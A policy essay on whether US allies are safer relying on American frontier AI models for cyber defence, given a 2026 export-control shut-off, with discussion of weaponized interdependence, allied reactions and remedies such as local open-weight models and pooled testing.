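If a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years and the ministry needs two years to switch encryption methods, the old method is safe enough only if attackers are at least 12 years from breaking it. An earlier warning lets the ministry start switching sooner, but it can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. This calculation applies here only if the weaknesses affect methods for keeping messages secret, not just methods for proving who sent them.

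The case for withholding the method is strong, because publishing it would help attackers before most organisations could switch. But secrecy may not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third developer might find them too. Others can also infer from the announcement that the search is worthwhile.

The order in which governments heard also matters, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Early knowledge of a weakness could help it spy on countries that have not yet switched. There is no public evidence that it has used this one, but a government that was not briefed might still wonder whether Washington was telling it everything. Britain's confirmation helps because a second government with its own expert cryptographers has vouched for the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027,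 which gives other organisations a date to aim for.

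## Does relying on American models make allies safer?

Relying on American models probably makes most allies safer for now. No ally could soon build an equally good model, and a flaw that defenders fix with an American model stays fixed even if they later lose access. Reliance is riskier for tasks that need a model every day, such as watching a network for intruders, because the US government can end access overnight. The affordable remedies mostly prepare an ally for losing access, whereas matching the American models would cost far more.

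### The bargain

An ally that uses a hosted model gets protection that it doesn't have the chips, money or people to develop itself, but a foreign company or government can cut off its access. The June shut-off lasted 18 days, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Suppose an American model lets a hospital's security team fix 80 serious flaws a year, while a weaker model on the hospital's own computers would let it fix 40. If the team loses the American model for 18 days, it fixes

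80 × (1 − 18/365) ≈ 76.

That is still nearly twice as many as with the weaker model. The team would have to lose access for half the year before the weaker model became the better choice. If the team kept the weaker model as a backup, it could fix about two more flaws during the shut-off.

But the average leaves out timing. If the hospital also uses the American model to spot intruders and loses access in the week of an attack, even a mediocre backup could be worth more than the whole year's extra fixes. A shut-off is also more likely during a political dispute or a security scare, so an ally can't assume it will come in a quiet week.

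The United States has withdrawn security help from a partner before, when it suspended intelligence support for Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* mentions this suspension and calls American frontier models "politically contingent". The reason for a withdrawal makes little difference to a defender who has lost access, but the Ukraine case does differ from the June directive. Ukraine lost its support during a quarrel with the White House, while officials gave a security reason for the directive and applied it to every foreign country.

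### How control of a hub becomes leverage

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a country can turn other countries' reliance on a shared network into power over them. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which someone can exploit their position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

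In many global networks, most traffic passes through a few hubs. One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, a service near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 financial institutions used it. A government can use a hub to cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or to watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, it needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that control. In their account, the United States used its internet companies to gather intelligence, but lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other countries off.

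Hosted AI models fit most of this theory. Anthropic and OpenAI are under American jurisdiction, and in June the government used export law to create a chokepoint, though on doubtful legal grounds.

The panopticon effect is possible too. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days, so an ally that uses Mythos to check a ministry's software may leave a record of its unpatched flaws with an American company. Under the PRISM surveillance programme, the US government had broad legal power to make technology companies hand over records about foreigners. There is no public evidence that it has used such powers to read allies' conversations with AI models. But The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reports that American agencies have been testing Mythos for spying as well as defence, so an ally has reason to want its records stored at home.

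The theory fits AI models less well in one respect, because they are easier to leave than SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so it gains little by switching alone, whereas a hospital can change models on its own. ENISA, for example, used OpenAI's models while it waited for Mythos 5. Farrell and Newman say that control is difficult in markets like oil, where buyers have many suppliers. But only a few companies supply frontier models, and the leading ones are American. An ally that uses both Anthropic and OpenAI is protected if one company changes its terms, but not if the US government restricts both, as it did within two weeks in June.

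Overusing this power can also weaken it. After the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think change would come faster if America's allies decided to leave, because they are best able to build alternatives.

Banks in Europe and America founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973 because they worried about having to rely on a messaging system that a New York bank was developing. Joint ownership meant they didn't have to depend on one company, but it didn't protect them from American pressure. In 2018 SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks after the United States restored sanctions, although European governments opposed the sanctions.

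### What allies said and did

European governments mostly asked for access and avoided a public fight. At the start of July, a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and could use GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Axios reports that an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on technology, expected to include frontier models. Regnier added that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The EU evidently saw a risk that Washington would ask for looser technology rules in return for access.

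The EU and several European governments had just signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure supplies of critical minerals and the other things AI depends on. Being trusted as suppliers had not freed them from White House restrictions on access to the strongest models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help design the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

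NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the export controls ended. Before the summit, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use every ability available to their adversaries if they moved first. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. That helps explain why allies wanted to run it on their own systems.

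The summit included little public discussion of the matter. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO's cyber policy, predicted that allies would talk about it privately because they avoid formal debates on subjects they disagree about. The US State Department's cyber bureau planned to send nobody because it was being reorganised. The American senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would go partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

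In its declaration, NATO said it was "adopting powerful AI models", but did not say in that passage who would supply them. This omission is poor evidence that the allies were satisfied. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), by the Estonian defence institute ICDS, explains that the European members' main unspoken aims were to avoid a public argument with the United States and to look united, and they achieved both.

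Some Europeans outside the summit drew a harsher conclusion. The Czech journalist Sedlák, in *Zákaz Mythosu je dalším „proplesknutím“ Evropy*, wrote that the US government had again shown it could cut Europe off from American technology at any time. Helsing, a German defence company, and Mistral, France's leading AI developer, already had an alliance to build military AI. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from that approach, but Bhadelia's description fits European governments, which kept asking for Mythos, accepted OpenAI's models, and continued to support companies at home.

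### Countries at the back of the queue

Countries outside the American alliances run much of the same software as America's allies. They get security patches at the same time but may install them later, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

Suppose attackers can exploit a flaw on the day its patch comes out, and the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days in a country with plenty of security staff but every 90 days in a country with few. After 60 days, 25% of systems are still exposed in the first country and 63% in the second. A programme that finds thousands of flaws can therefore make slow countries less safe for a while, even though every patch is free. Criminals with no particular target will also move on to the countries that are still exposed.

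An American company also has little reason to scan a tax program that only firms in one small country use. But an attack through such a program can spread to other countries, as NotPetya did through Ukrainian accounting software. The United States and its allies would therefore gain from including at least some defenders in poorer countries.

Access to a model would not be enough by itself. Jili (2026), in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, treats Mythos as a question of institutional capacity as well as access. A national agency with three analysts could not check and repair hundreds of flaws, whichever model found them. Buying equipment to become more independent does not always help either. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), an article based on research in Kenya, argues that digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own technology, does not always bring more autonomy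 and can deepen dependence. For example, a government that borrows to build a national data centre may end up relying on the foreign company that maintains it.

Training and money for repairs would probably help these countries more than a Mythos account. Advance notice would also help. Whoever finds a flaw could tell national cyber agencies which widely used products will need an urgent update the following week, without revealing the flaw, so that the agencies can have staff ready.

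### The case for accepting dependence

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, made the American government's fullest argument against national AI systems in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026). He predicts that if forty governments each build their own cloud and model, they will spend billions on companies too small to survive and always be copying last year's breakthrough. He would rather see trusted countries each contribute what they do best. When the United States had no major maker of 5G network equipment, its companies bought from allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over the network.

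Helberg is right that building its own model would be wasteful for a small country, since the model would be expensive and probably worse than one it could download. The 5G example is less convincing, because a provider can cut off access to a hosted model, whereas a phone mast keeps working after it is sold. American networks could also choose between several allied suppliers. Helberg's essay, published on 23 June, does not mention the ban on foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was still in force at the time.

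Wide sharing also raises the risk of leaks. If each organisation with access has a 1 in 500 chance each year of letting an attacker take over its account, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is about 10% with 50 organisations and 63% with 500. This is a good reason to limit how many organisations have access and to demand strong security, but not to prefer American ones. A careless American company adds more risk than a careful Danish one, and the provider can close a stolen account in either country.

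Allies may also be less exposed than the argument over Mythos suggests. Hakmeh (2026), in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, reports that attacks on Europe are becoming more frequent and more damaging, but that most still exploit long-known weaknesses. Defenders don't need the best model to install an overdue update or remove a former employee's account. Losing Mythos for a few weeks would therefore leave most European organisations about as vulnerable as before, and neglecting basic security for that long could be much worse. This may change as attackers get models that find new flaws cheaply.

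### Ways to depend less

"Middle powers" are countries that have some wealth and influence but are not superpowers. The Chatham House report *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives them four options: specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, pool resources with similar countries, or hedge by using several providers. It describes full technological independence as unrealistic. Most allies already combine more than one of these options.

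The practical remedies differ widely in what they cost and how soon they would work.

| Remedy | Cost | Time | Protection if the US withdraws access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic frontier model | Hundreds of millions of euros, rising to billions | Years | Strong, if the model is good enough | Companies exist, but none is at the frontier |
| Pooled capacity | Similar, but shared | Years for a model, months for a joint testing team | Strong for a model, partial for a team | EU agencies already test code together; a shared frontier model is a proposal |
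| Open-weight model run locally | Computers and staff | Weeks | Good, but some months behind the frontier | In use |
| Guaranteed notice | Little money, but needs American consent | However long talks take | Time to switch | Proposal |
| Shared findings | Staff to check, fix and install | Immediate | Existing fixes remain | Running and partly funded |

Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, argued for European frontier models in an October essay called *Build or surrender*. A model's owner can raise its price, limit its use or withdraw it, whereas nobody owns the basic rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. Mensch estimates that European companies already pay American cloud and software firms more than €260 billion a year, according to Huxiu's Chinese article *造，还是投降？* (2026).

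Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mistral-Chef* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, leans towards using AI widely instead of building frontier models. Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, sides with Mensch. Max Junestrand, whose Swedish company Legora sells AI tools to lawyers, thinks a competitive European frontier developer is unrealistic. All three businessmen have an interest in the answer, since Mensch and Kutylowski sell models and Junestrand builds on models that others make.

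For cyber defence, von der Leyen's position is more practical in the short term. Opponents of a European frontier model put the cost at hundreds of millions of euros for one generation and billions for the next, and a model that arrives a year late gives defenders no head start. Mensch's argument is stronger over a decade. Without its own developers, Europe would lose the people who know how to train such models, and would find it harder to start again if access to American models ended for good.

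Sharing the cost would make a European model more affordable. Europe did something similar with Galileo, the satellite navigation system it built partly because the American military controls GPS. Galileo took more than a decade and about €10 billion to begin public services in 2016. Most new phones can now use both systems, so Europeans have a backup and can still use GPS. But unlike navigation satellites, which stay useful for years, frontier models fall behind within months, so countries would have to keep paying for new ones.

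Smaller joint projects could help sooner. Chatham House argued in June that earlier cyber crises show middle powers are stronger when they work together, and in October its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called on Britain to help organise them. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) also favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, wants middle powers to build new networks of cooperation but also to "cultivate sovereign power". None of these recommendations comes with a budget. Britain's AI Security Institute and ENISA show that public bodies can test models and find flaws, so a group of countries could start by sharing testers and results.

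Another idea is to bargain as a group. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) criticises a proposal by the policy writer Anton Leicht that Europe should build on its industrial data and expertise by working closely with American frontier developers. She also criticises *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe declines after losing access to frontier models. Her main objection in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) is to the suggestion that Europe should concede almost anything in return for access, including energy and permit incentives for American data centres.

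Caffarra has a good point that a factory can't take its records back once they have helped train someone else's model, which makes them a weak bargaining tool. Europe gets more leverage from things it supplies continuously. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Threatening to withhold them would harm Europe too, but it would give the United States a reason to hesitate before cutting off an ally.

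**Running open-weight models locally** is the quickest protection against both shut-offs and foreign surveillance. It can also be cheap. Huxiu reports that one Mistral customer replaced Mistral's models with the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs.

In the same case, the customer became less dependent on Mistral but more dependent on Chinese developers, who decide whether to publish the next version and on what terms. A copy that worked well in June will be out of date by the following summer. An ally should also check such a model for hidden weaknesses, which can be hard to find, before using it to defend a ministry.

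A local model works best as a backup. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) includes interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, among the foundations of AI sovereignty. For a security team, this means building its tools so that it can replace one model with another in an afternoon, and practising the switch before it is needed.

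An agreement could require the United States to warn allies before it withdraws a model. If a team needs 30 days to move its work to another model, 60 days' notice would remove most of the harm. The planned EU-US dialogue would be a natural place to negotiate this, but a general right to notice appears to be only an idea.

Its weakness is that Washington would almost certainly want an exception for emergencies, and officials treated the June bypass as an emergency. Allies might do better to ask for a written promise that their cyber agencies would regain access early, as selected American organisations did in June. That would protect the most important defenders and still let officials suspend access for everyone else. A contract with the company alone could not promise this, because a company has to obey an export order.

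Patches based on shared findings keep working whatever the US government later decides, and they also reach countries that aren't trusted with the model. Some of the repair work is funded, including by $35 million in credits from Anthropic, but credits don't pay the people who install patches at a hospital in Kenya or Italy.

The provider still chooses what to scan and when to share the results, but allies that do some of the searching for flaws themselves can depend less on those choices. American users of the same software can also install the fixes that came from ENISA's work, so the more flaws allies find, the more the United States would lose by shutting them out.
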